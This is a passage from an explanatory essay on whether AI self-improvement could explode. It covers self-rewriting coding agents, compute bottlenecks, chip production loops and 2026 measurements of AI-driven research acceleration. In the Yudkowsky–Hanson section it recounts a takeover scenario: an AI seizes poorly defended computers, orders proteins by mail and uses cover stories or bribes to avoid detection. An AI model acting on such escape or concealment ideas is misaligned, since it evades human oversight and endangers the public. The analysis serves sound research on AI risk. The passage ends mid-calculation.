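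1. The run starts with one deliberately simple agent. It consists of a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose weights never change, and a scaffold with two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files.
2. A selection program picks an agent from an archive of all the working versions so far. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent has some chance.
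3. The chosen agent studies the logs of its own attempts at a benchmark, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code.
4. The resulting agent attempts a set of programming tasks. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on SWE-bench, where agents try to fix problems in real software projects, and another 80 on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. They also tried the scaffold from the SWE-bench run with two models that had not been used to find it.

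| Model and benchmark | Original scaffold | Rewritten scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| o3-mini, Polyglot (separate run) | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, SWE-bench | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| o3-mini, SWE-bench | 23.0% | 33.0% |

The changes were ordinary software engineering. The rewritten agents could view selected lines of a file and replace a single passage, whereas the original agent had to handle the whole file. They also made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best one.

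How much the scaffold helped depended heavily on the model. With the original scaffold, Claude 3.7 did no better than the older Claude 3.5, but it gained 40 points with the rewritten scaffold. OpenAI's o3-mini gained only 10. The gains therefore can't be divided into separate shares for the tools and the model, since each makes the other more useful.

The best evidence that the improvements built on one another comes from a comparison run in which the original agent made every modification, even as the agents it modified got better. Scores rose early and soon levelled off. When the improved agents did the modifying, scores rose higher, presumably because a better programmer is also better at reprogramming itself. Zhang and colleagues describe an early plateau only in the comparison run, and they leave open whether the full system would have kept improving beyond 80 rounds.

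The archive also mattered. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, from rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. A system that always built on its latest version did worse, because one bad change made the next improvement harder.

The experiment has a serious weakness as evidence for foom because its first agent was much worse than what human engineers had already built. After about two weeks and considerable expense, the best agent roughly matched the leading open-source agent whose results the SWE-bench team had been able to reproduce, but still fell short of the best closed commercial systems. The run shows that an agent can catch up with human tool-builders on a task like this, but not how fast it would improve after passing them. The agent also could not change the selection program or its own model, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the model limits what any scaffold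 can achieve. They leave an agent that retrains its own model to future work.

Other systems have removed some of these restrictions. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent partly by all its descendants, and Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its tools while working on a task. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) adds that Hyperagents and Gödel Agent can edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. Giving the agent control over more of the loop raises the share of the work that an improvement can affect, as defined in the earlier arithmetic, though model training usually remains outside the agent's control.

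### One model, two scores

Claude 3.7 gained 40 points from a new scaffold, and a company's best model could benefit in the same way. For example, it might solve 60 percent of a set of interactive puzzles with a plain harness and, on the same day, nearly all of them with a harness that manages its memory better.

A poor harness can hide a model's ability, so a company that finds a better one might see a sudden jump in performance without training anything. From outside, this could look like foom. But two scores from the same day, each with a different harness, don't measure growth over time or whether the model could have designed the better harness itself. The lower score doesn't measure the bare model's ability either, since the plain harness is also a tool. Once a score is close to 100 percent, the benchmark can register little further improvement.

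Acting is also unusually easy in a computer puzzle, because the puzzle responds to every move at once and a wrong move does little harm. Outside a computer, an AI may have to wait to see what its action did.

### Waiting for the world

The parts of a project that better thinking doesn't shorten limit how much it can speed up the whole. Suppose a project takes twelve months, of which people spend ten thinking and two waiting for experiments. An AI that could do all the thinking instantly would still need two months, so it would finish the project six times as fast. If people spent half of the time waiting, the AI would finish only twice as fast.

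Automation can remove some of the waiting, because a robot laboratory can work through nights and weekends. Other delays come from the thing being studied. Human cells in a dish typically take about a day to divide, and a trial of a drug for a slow disease has to last long enough for the disease to progress. Adding laboratories saves time only if some experiments can run without waiting for the results of others.

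An AI could need fewer rounds of experiments if it chose them better or replaced some of them with simulations. Simulation works best where the theory is reliable, as it is for the strength of a steel beam. For a new drug, the simulation itself may need years of experiments before anyone can trust it.

Hanson pointed out that manufacturers often don't know how they achieve the quality they do. They would like to automate all of their skilled labour, but nobody has worked out how. Since this knowledge isn't written down, an AI would have to learn much of it by making things and seeing which ones fail.

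It would also depend on its suppliers. Yudkowsky used this point against UberTool. Engelbart needed Intel for chips and a utility for electricity, and a company can't speed up work that happens at its suppliers. A self-improvement loop compounds only through the steps that its owner controls. (AI that helps to design chips brings one more of those steps inside.)

Some effectors avoid most of these delays because everything they act on is already digital, so they need no factory or laboratory. Yudkowsky imagined an AI on a thousand processors that would need fifty years to make the improvements it already had in mind. It might take over poorly defended computers on the internet, or legally rent a large number of them. He supposed that 10,000 times as much computing power might make its self-improvement only ten times as fast. That would still cut the fifty years to five, and every later improvement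 to its code would apply to all of the new machines. But the AI can make this gain from seizing existing computers only once, because after it has them all, someone has to build more.

### Proteins ordered online

Yudkowsky supposed that an AI could begin to act on the physical world by ordering proteins by mail from a laboratory, which would deliver each order within 72 hours. These proteins would be its first step towards molecular machinery.

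Hanson thought an AI would struggle to build its equipment unnoticed if production depended on many outside suppliers. Yudkowsky replied that a clever AI could invent cover stories or offer bribes, and that most laboratories already outsourced such work, so one more order would raise no alarm. When Hanson suggested that taking over the world might need more than a few mail-order proteins, Yudkowsky asked why, pointing out that ribosomes, the structures in living cells that make proteins, are already fairly general molecular factories and can reproduce themselves.

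Hanson answered that the scenario assumed an extreme degree of intelligence. A week-old AI whose only visible act was to order some proteins would have to know how to turn them into an industry more powerful than the rest of the world's.

At 72 hours per order, the AI could complete two rounds of trial and correction in its first week and about 120 in a year. It could order thousands of designs in each round, but it would have to wait for the results before using them to plan the next. If the machinery took 50 successive rounds, the orders alone would take 150 days. A rise within weeks therefore requires designs that work almost at the first attempt.

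Prediction has become easier since 2008. DeepMind's AlphaFold can predict the shapes of most natural proteins well, which spares biologists many experiments. But a molecular factory would also depend on how its parts move, bind and assemble, and a good prediction of their shapes isn't enough to work all of that out.

The delays would matter most at the beginning. If the AI got machinery that could copy itself and build what it needed, it could stop ordering from suppliers. Yudkowsky described atoms as "an unlimited supply of perfectly machined spare parts" for a group with that technology, which could then run the whole loop, including manufacturing, in one place. Hanson doubted that fully automated production would necessarily be local, since large plants are often cheaper. He also found it far from obvious that anyone could fully automate manufacturing without first having full AI.

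### Progress that drifts from real usefulness

Both men assumed that the AI would know whether it was improving. Tom Reed questions that assumption in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026). He argues that AI researchers confined to a data centre would keep getting better at their tests without getting equally good at the work the tests represent. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target.

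Reed starts from the claim that nobody gets good at most things without practice. AI companies lack records of people doing most kinds of work, as opposed to writing about it. His example is the card game Dominion. The internet is full of strategy advice for it, and Claude can write compellingly about the game but isn't great at playing it. Programming is the exception, because the text programmers write is the work itself.

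Reed gives two reasons to doubt that an AI could replace real-world practice with simulations it builds itself. First, an AI can't reliably judge success at a task it doesn't yet understand. He points out that even in programming, where grading is comparatively easy, human maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept. Second, some tasks require information that doesn't exist until someone acts. An AI can't work out what customers will pay for a new product just by thinking if the customers haven't decided. Reed takes this point from the economists Friedrich Hayek and Ludwig von Mises, who argued that markets produce knowledge that no central planner could have collected beforehand. He also cites his own experience with Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours. He spends weeks preparing a strategy, but it becomes irrelevant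 within about five minutes of play.

A little arithmetic shows what this would do to a self-improvement loop. Suppose an AI creates many possible successors and keeps the one with the highest test score. Each score is the sum of the successor's real usefulness and an error, because the test differs from the world. If the two are independent and both follow bell curves, the share of an above-average score that reflects real usefulness is, on average,

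V / (V + E)

where V is the variance of usefulness and E the variance of the error. If they are equal, a successor that scores four points above average is on average only two points better in reality. If E is three times V, it is one point better.

An imperfect test therefore slows the loop but doesn't necessarily stop it. If maintainers had rejected half of the Darwin Gödel Machine's accepted solutions both before and after the run, its true score would still have risen by a factor of 2.5, from 10 to 25 percent. For progress to stall, the real share must fall as the AI improves, which could happen if each generation learned to exploit the test's weaknesses or if its work became too difficult to test. Reed gives good reasons to expect this in politics, business and war, where a made-up test might have almost no connection with success, but he has no measurements of how fast it would happen.

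Reed also considers whether continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience while at work, might make the lack of earlier practice unimportant. An AI could then leave the data centre without these skills but learn them almost at once. Reed answers that "Intelligence can't explode in a vacuum," because researchers could not tell a good continual-learning algorithm from a bad one without a wide range of real problems to try it on. This is the weakest step in his argument, since researchers could hold back some of the many games, programming languages and scientific datasets they already have and test how quickly a new algorithm learns them. Success wouldn't guarantee that the algorithm could learn diplomacy, but it would be evidence. Forethought's expectation that learning methods transfer better than skills do depends on tests of this kind.

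Reed expects superintelligence to arrive through the slow work of putting AI into businesses and collecting the results, perhaps one industry at a time. AI companies could also recreate parts of the economy by building factories and recording the workers, but that would take time and a lot of money. He accepts that these companies already have excellent feedback on programming, because they are their own customers.

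That exception is important to the foom hypothesis because programming makes up much of AI research. An isolated system might keep getting better at building AI for some time before its lack of experience elsewhere held it back. A commenter on Reed's essay raised a related objection, that companies will put AI into the easiest industries first, and those might supply enough experience for broader abilities to emerge. An online shop, for instance, can learn within hours whether a change to its website increases sales, while a hospital may need years to learn whether a new treatment helps.

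## Compute and experiments as the limit

New data, algorithms and tools all have to be tested to find out which of them work. In AI research, that usually means running experiments on chips, which are scarce. Some critics therefore argue that none of the three matters most, because a company with a million AI researchers could still test only as many ideas as its chips allow.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, summarizes the argument before disputing it. On this argument, nobody can tell by thinking alone which ideas for a better model will work. Clever researchers can waste less compute on badly planned experiments, but eventually there is no waste left to cut. Progress then slows, because each new idea takes more experiments to find than the last.

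### A formula for the bottleneck

Economists have a standard formula for combining two inputs that can partly replace each other:

Y = (αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here K is the compute available for experiments, L is research labour (by people or AIs), and Y is research output. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute matters at the starting point. The parameter ρ determines σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour:

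σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

If σ is below 1, compute and labour are *complements*, and when one is scarce, adding more of the other eventually stops helping. If σ is above 1, they are *substitutes*, and enough labour can make up for a shortage of compute.

Suppose α is 0.5, K stays at 1, and AI raises L from 1 to 100. With σ = 0.5, ρ is −1, and

Y = 1/(0.5 + 0.5/100) ≈ 1.98

More labour can never push Y past 2, because the labour term can only shrink to zero. With σ = 2, ρ is 0.5, and

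Y = (0.5 + 0.5 × 10)² ≈ 30

with no ceiling at all. The same hundredfold increase in labour, on the same chips, doubles research output in one case and multiplies it by 30 in the other.

| Labour L | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 10 | 32 | 266 |
| 100,000 | 2.0 | 20 | 316 | about 25,000 |
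| Unlimited | 2 | 32 | no ceiling | no ceiling |

The ceilings also depend on α. If compute mattered much less at the starting point, with α at 0.1, the ceiling for σ = 0.5 would be 10 instead of 2.

A self-improvement loop raises L repeatedly, so σ changes the condition for an explosion. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) work out three cases for AI that can fully replace human researchers on a fixed stock of chips. If σ is above 1, the usual condition applies, and r, the returns to research, must exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1, r must exceed 1/(1 − α), where α is compute's weight. If that weight is two thirds, r would have to exceed 3, and of the historical estimates that Eth and Davidson collected, only those for satisfiability solvers and for algorithms in general are that high. If σ is below 1, progress explodes only if ideas get easier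 to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible, since human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion.

### What the companies' spending reveals

Economists have estimated σ in other industries. One estimate for American manufacturing is 0.7. If that held for AI, software could progress at most five or six times as fast as today, however many AI researchers joined in. According to Davidson, published estimates of ρ run from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling between about 2 and 100 times today's speed. But an AI laboratory can often experiment on a small version of its system, whereas a washing-machine factory can't replace a full-sized machine with a small trial version.

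Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ in AI research itself. They collected figures on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Their method assumes that a company does its research as cheaply as it can. When compute gets cheaper relative to researchers, the company buys more compute per employee, and the strength of this response reveals σ:

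ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/p) + constant

where H is the number of employees, w their wage and p the price of compute. If wages double relative to the price of compute, compute per employee doubles when σ is 1 and quadruples when σ is 2.

Their baseline estimate of σ is 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. They also estimated σ using a model in which research needs *near-frontier experiments*, which are about as large as the company's biggest training runs. If those runs become ten times larger, each experiment needs ten times as much compute. This model gave an estimate of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of experiments grows too.

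Both estimates come from the same spending history, in which compute took a growing share of the companies' research budgets relative to wages over the decade. Measured in raw calculations, compute became far cheaper, but the companies bought so much more of it that its share of spending rose, as happens when buyers can substitute one input for another. If compute is instead measured in near-frontier experiments, its price rose faster than wages because training runs grew so quickly. The companies still spent a larger share on it, as buyers do when they can't manage without something. Choosing between the estimates therefore requires knowing which unit research depends on, and spending records alone don't show that.

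The data are also thin. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute. They took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that it could make the second estimate "badly wrong". Both results hold up when they leave out 2024 or use only DeepMind, which has the best wage figures. But when they calculate compute prices differently, the baseline estimate falls from above 1 to 0.89. They call that result qualitatively similar, though 0.89 is too close to 1 to be sure which side the true value is on. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, describes the findings as inconclusive.

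### Getting more out of the same chips

Davidson's main reply is that research needs experiments rather than compute itself, and that AI researchers could increase the number of experiments in several ways.

- **Smaller experiments.** They could test an idea on small models and extrapolate the result.
- **Better choice of experiments.** They could think longer about which ideas deserve a test and stop a run as soon as it looks hopeless. AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* added that AI labour could remove the subtle bugs that spoil experiments.
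- **More efficient software.** When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability.

More efficient software could remove the bottleneck from the formula. If every doubling of software efficiency doubles both the number of AI researchers and the number of experiments they can run, then Y doubles too, whatever the value of σ. The condition for an explosion is then again that r exceeds 1.

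A sceptic can answer that these are the wrong experiments to count, since some designs show their advantage only at large scale. If a design's advantage over its rival roughly triples with every hundredfold increase in compute, one that is five or six times as efficient in a full training run would show no advantage in a test with a thousandth of the compute, and a researcher might well discard it. More efficient software doesn't solve this, because the company also uses it to train larger models, so the experiments have to grow too.

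Davidson argues that if near-frontier experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed over the past ten years, and it didn't. Training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips during that time, so the number of these experiments that the world could run fell considerably. This is a good point but not a decisive one. The number of researchers grew over the same years, which may have hidden a slowdown. And if part of the measured progress came from running old ideas on bigger computers, as Gundlach and colleagues believe, then larger training runs produced some of the progress that Davidson cites as evidence against the bottleneck.

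He has several other reasons for doubting the economic estimates:

- Economists usually study cases in which the ratio of labour to capital changes about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude.
- Their estimates also cover more workers, not cleverer or faster ones. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best employee instead of the median one.
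- Bottlenecks tend to be weaker in the long run, perhaps because companies reorganise production around whatever has become plentiful. In a factory this takes years, but fast-thinking AIs might reorganise their research in days or weeks.

In principle, labour could replace compute completely, since enough AIs could work through a neural network's calculations in their heads. Davidson offers this only as a toy example. The AIs would themselves run on chips, and this would be an extremely wasteful way to use them.

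He also finds low ceilings implausible in themselves. He can't believe that trillions of superintelligent researchers joining a laboratory tomorrow would speed up progress less than tenfold. The researchers Forethought interviewed were less sure, and guessed that abundant AI labour would make progress between 2 and 20 times as fast. Davidson's best guess puts ρ between −0.2 and 0, or σ between about 0.83 and 1. In the table, the two ends of that range give fairly similar results for a hundredfold increase in labour (6 and 10) but very different ones for a 100,000-fold increase (20 and 316). He concludes that compute probably wouldn't block a software intelligence explosion at the start but might well do so later. He gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that software alone raises effective training compute 100,000-fold in under a year.

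His last argument is that AI needs only one route to superintelligence. If large experiments are too expensive, researchers can work on scaffolds or training data, which are often cheaper to test. Cunningham and colleagues warn that such progress might come in short spurts, because the parts of a system that AI can't yet improve would soon limit the whole system. They expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, as in making a finished model run faster, and least with new architectures, where checking takes many.

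A company might also fail to coordinate so much labour. Epoch AI suggests that the tools for dividing up research and combining the results limit how much research a company can do at once. On that view, a million new AI researchers would at first interfere with one another's work. But the tools can improve, and Anthropic's system for running teams of agents is an early example.

### How much compute goes to experiments

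AI labs already use far more compute for finding out what works than for the final training runs of the models they release. Denain and Wu (2026) compared three companies in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*.

| Company and period | Spending on research and development compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
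| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The remaining 77 to 90 percent of spending is an upper limit for experiments, because it also includes synthetic training data and models that the companies never released. Epoch AI counts the trial runs that prepare for a final run as part of this remainder. Experiments probably account for a smaller share of computation than of spending, since chips sit idle more often between short runs than during one long run.

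Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier, according to its IPO prospectus, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.9 billion of this, about two thirds, went to training, research and internal use. Anthropic doesn't disclose how much of that was for experiments.

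AI researchers run on the same chips as their experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months, according to Cunningham and colleagues, so the share must have started at 1 percent or less. In October, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents was doubling roughly every month. The worked example held K constant while L rose a hundredfold, but on a fixed stock of chips, each additional AI researcher leaves a little less compute for testing ideas.

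High spending on experiments doesn't prove that they are a bottleneck. If companies divide their budgets sensibly, an input's share of spending shows how much a little more of it would help today. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If compute accounts for the other two thirds, then 1 percent more labour raises research output by about a third of a percent. That holds whether σ is 0.5 or 2, and the value of σ makes a difference only when labour grows many times over.

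### Testing the bottleneck directly

Whitfill and Wu planned to follow their study with randomised trials. Their later paper with Cunningham describes such a trial, in which a laboratory would give its research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute and compare their progress. Random assignment would remove the main weakness of the spending data, in which wages, chip prices and the size of training runs all changed together. Because the trial would be expensive, Cunningham and colleagues suggest two cheaper alternatives. A laboratory could vary AI labour instead of human labour, or ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

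The survey would be easy to run but hard to interpret. With α at 0.5, doubling the number of researchers raises output by 33 percent if σ is 0.5, by 41 percent if it is 1 and by 46 percent if it is 2. No manager can estimate output precisely enough to tell these cases apart. A hundredfold increase in researchers would separate them clearly, as in the worked example, but only AI labour is cheap enough to try it.

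Another useful experiment would test whether ideas that work best in small training runs also work best in large ones. If they nearly always do, Davidson's reply about smaller experiments is sound. But the large runs would have to be close to frontier scale, and only a few companies can afford them.

In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues still listed the randomised trials and the manager surveys among the data they wanted. In the closest published work, METR (2026) compared what a company's research money buys when spent on AI agents and when spent on people. Agents currently do better on small budgets and people on large ones, because the returns to spending on agents diminish faster. The budget at which people overtake agents, the *expenditure horizon*, measures how far agents can replace human researchers, but not how far either can replace compute.

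### Making more chips

The stock of chips is fixed only in the short run. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes three feedback loops, two of which would add computing power. In the *software loop*, AI improves algorithms, data and scaffolds. In the *chip-technology loop*, AI does the research of companies such as Nvidia (chip design), TSMC (chip manufacturing) and ASML (chipmaking machines), so each chip does more calculations. In the *chip-production loop*, robots mine the materials and build and run the factories, so the number of chips grows.

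| Loop | Main delay in each round | Chance that it accelerates on its own | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model | 50% | Trillion-fold |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and make the new chips | 65% | Million-fold |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | 80% | 100,000-fold, using energy captured on Earth |

Forethought calls these numbers very rough, and they leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war. The slowest loop is the most likely to accelerate because its returns are the easiest to achieve. If twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, the loop needs only a slight improvement in robot technology to speed up, as long as raw materials don't run short. For chip technology, Forethought uses historical returns to research of about 5, in line with the figure for Moore's law. It puts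 the chance of acceleration at about 75 percent for the first two loops together and 90 percent for all three.

If compute and labour are complements, the chip loops would determine how fast AI improves. With σ at 0.5 and unlimited AI labour, research output is 2K, so it grows as fast as the supply of compute. Cunningham and colleagues report that the world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. If that rate held and r stayed the same, software would settle into steady growth, as it did with human researchers, instead of exploding. Software growth would accelerate only if compute growth did too.

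An AI company can also use the money its models earn to buy more chips, long before robots build any. Even this is slow by the standards of foom. Anthropic buys computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware, and Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition stopped at least 20 US data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

AI might shorten these delays. Forethought points out that fruit flies, brains included, can double in number within days, so biological computing equipment can already be copied that fast. It adds that a fly's brain, unlike a chip, can't run arbitrary programs, and that flexible hardware might take longer to make. In one scenario that Forethought finds fairly plausible, better software improves AI about a thousandfold, then progress stalls until more chips are available. In another, software improves a millionfold or more within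 months, and the resulting AI finds ways to build chips so quickly that there is no noticeable pause. Until AI makes such a discovery, one round of either chip loop takes far longer than Yudkowsky's weeks or hours, so a foom at that speed would have to start on existing chips.

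## How strong the loop is in 2026

AI companies now publish figures on how much of their research AI does, and these figures have risen steeply. But the strength of a self-improvement loop depends on how much each improvement in AI speeds up the next, which the figures don't measure directly. Estimating this requires knowing whether AI's work makes research faster, whether faster research makes models improve faster, and whether the gain would keep growing without more staff or chips.

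### What the companies report

Most of the published figures come from Anthropic, which collected them about itself.

| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code that Claude wrote | Low single digits, January 2025 | Over 80%, May 2026 |
| Lines of code merged per engineer per day | 2024 level | About 8 times that level, spring 2026 |
| How much faster Claude makes a program that trains a small model | About 3 times, May 2025 | About 52 times, April 2026 |
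| How often Claude beats human researchers at research decisions | 50%, models of 2025 | 64%, April 2026 |
| Share of research and development that Claude "leads" | Under 1%, February 2026 | 26%, August 2026 |

*Merged* code is code that the company has accepted into its shared programs. The first four measures come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, and the last from a post the company published in September. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes the work Claude leads as work that AI completes on its own with only high-level human supervision, and gives 1 percent for March as the starting point. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so a model that overrates Claude's independence would inflate the result.

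In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI announced in September that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". By this it means a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the priorities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), a person had to step in during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully.

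### Why more code need not mean faster research

The share of code written by AI does not show how many of the ideas came from AI. If a researcher works out a change and Claude writes it, every line counts as Claude's. The number of lines is no better as a measure of progress, because when code takes little effort to produce, people write programs they would not have bothered with before.

When Claude leads a piece of work from start to finish, it saves at most the time that work used to take. If Claude did 26 percent of Anthropic's research instantly and the rest took as long as before, the research overall would go about 1.35 times as fast. The real gain could be larger, since Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, if Claude mainly leads quick tasks.

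The 52-fold gain on the training program probably wouldn't carry over to a full-sized model either. Engineers have already put years of work into the programs that train Claude, so there is less waste to remove. AlphaEvolve likewise sped up a single operation but barely shortened Gemini's training.

Researchers' estimates of how much faster they work with AI vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey of technical workers, who reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a survey of Anthropic staff, who reported about 4 times with Claude Mythos Preview. By October 2026, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model put the figure at around 12 times, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. These latest estimates came partly from informal Slack polls. METR (2026) had already objected in May to the sample size, coarse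 questions and framing of an Anthropic staff survey. METR's earlier research had also found that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

Research also requires judging which results are worth having, which is harder to measure than code output. Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected the results in both case studies. Repeating one of them with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced a similar outcome. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, and Chan and colleagues mention an automated system whose paper passed peer review at a workshop of a top machine-learning conference.

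### Is progress itself faster?

A better test is whether the resulting models are improving at an increasing rate. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks, had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The rise is fast but steady, and a strengthening loop should make it steeper.

Anthropic has its own formal test in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of its models. As Cotra summarises it, AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress if capabilities improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if the cause is plausibly AI's own work on AI rather than extra compute or other inputs. In the system card (a technical report that accompanies a model) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, Anthropic found no sustained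 doubling attributable to AI. However, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, from the newsletter thezvi, reports that the card put the speedup at a factor of 1.5 or more.

Six weeks later METR published the most thorough measurement so far. Its researchers worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed staff. They used Anthropic's version of Epoch's index and included unreleased Anthropic models. The score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR allows for a wider range, 1.3 to 3, in its overall conclusion about well-defined tasks. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, but was very uncertain about that figure.

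The measured gains are smaller when the measure is closer to actual progress. Claude makes a small program run 52 times as fast, and Anthropic's engineers merge 8 times as much code as in 2024, but the company's models are improving about twice as fast as before.

Even so, the result surprised many people who follow the subject closely. thezvi reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. METR's estimate is higher than earlier ones partly because it includes unreleased models. Anthropic's earlier figure of 1.7, in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, left out the newest of these. Public scores can therefore rise steadily even if progress is faster inside one company. Epoch's trend also follows whichever company leads, and one laboratory can speed up for a while by catching up with the others.

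Whether Anthropic has met its own test is a close call. The company said in its share-offering filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks it already has. METR's central estimate falls slightly short of a doubling. If AI accounts for 80 percent of the rise from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would have brought the pace to about 1.7. METR also compared the past year with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, and noted that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If so, comparing with the fastest sustained earlier rate, as Anthropic's test requires, would give a smaller ratio. But METR's range easily includes a full doubling. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day, called it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models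 had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

Nobody outside Anthropic can resolve the main weaknesses of this measurement. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the improvement on other work. The evidence that AI caused most of the acceleration is largely secret, and METR concedes that much of the redacted material has several plausible interpretations. ETV Bharat reports that McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that publishing the causes of the speedup would help others go faster, and that he promised an analysis by the company.

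Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, adds that Anthropic commissioned the study, which appeared just before the share offering, and that METR has close ties to the industry it monitors. According to KSL, METR takes no payment for its work, though AI companies let it use their models for free.

### How much faster the researchers would have to work

Cotra reasons that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two.

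1. Models improve because of more training compute and better algorithms. The growth of compute did not accelerate, so algorithms must account for all of the extra progress. If they used to contribute between half and two thirds of the total, they must now improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times, because the size of the speedup and AI's share in it are uncertain.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. Cotra gives them equal weight and assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1. Research output then grows with the square root of labour, so labour must have become 4 to 9 times as productive.
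3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. To keep up the new pace for months, AI's help has to keep growing, which raises Cotra's estimate to around 10.

Cotra means that each researcher gets ten days of work done in a day, which is more than a team of ten would do, since ten people get in one another's way. Her figure is close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported, but she describes it as very uncertain, and METR considers the staff polls very weak evidence.

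If METR is right that algorithms improved 2.5 times as fast, then either AI labour replaces compute more easily than an elasticity of 0.5 implies, or Anthropic also had many more chips for experiments. At that elasticity, with equal weights on labour and compute, AI labour alone could at most have doubled research output, which is too little to produce the speedup. Anthropic may well have had the extra chips, since its spending on compute nearly quadrupled in a year and METR ruled out faster growth only in training compute.

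### Would the acceleration sustain itself?

A doubled pace doesn't prove that the loop sustains itself, because a loop just below the threshold can also bring large gains. Cunningham and colleagues therefore estimate the threshold. They call an acceleration *self-sustaining* if AI alone can keep speeding up progress, with no growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. In their main model this requires

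r × x × c > 1

where r is the returns to research, x is the response of research effort to AI's capability, and c is the response of capability to better algorithms. In the simpler model where AI does all the research, x and c multiply to 1 and only r matters. While people still do much of the work, x and c need estimates of their own.

They calculate as follows.

1. **Returns to research.** Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, and research effort has also roughly tripled each year. Dividing one growth rate by the other gives r = 1.
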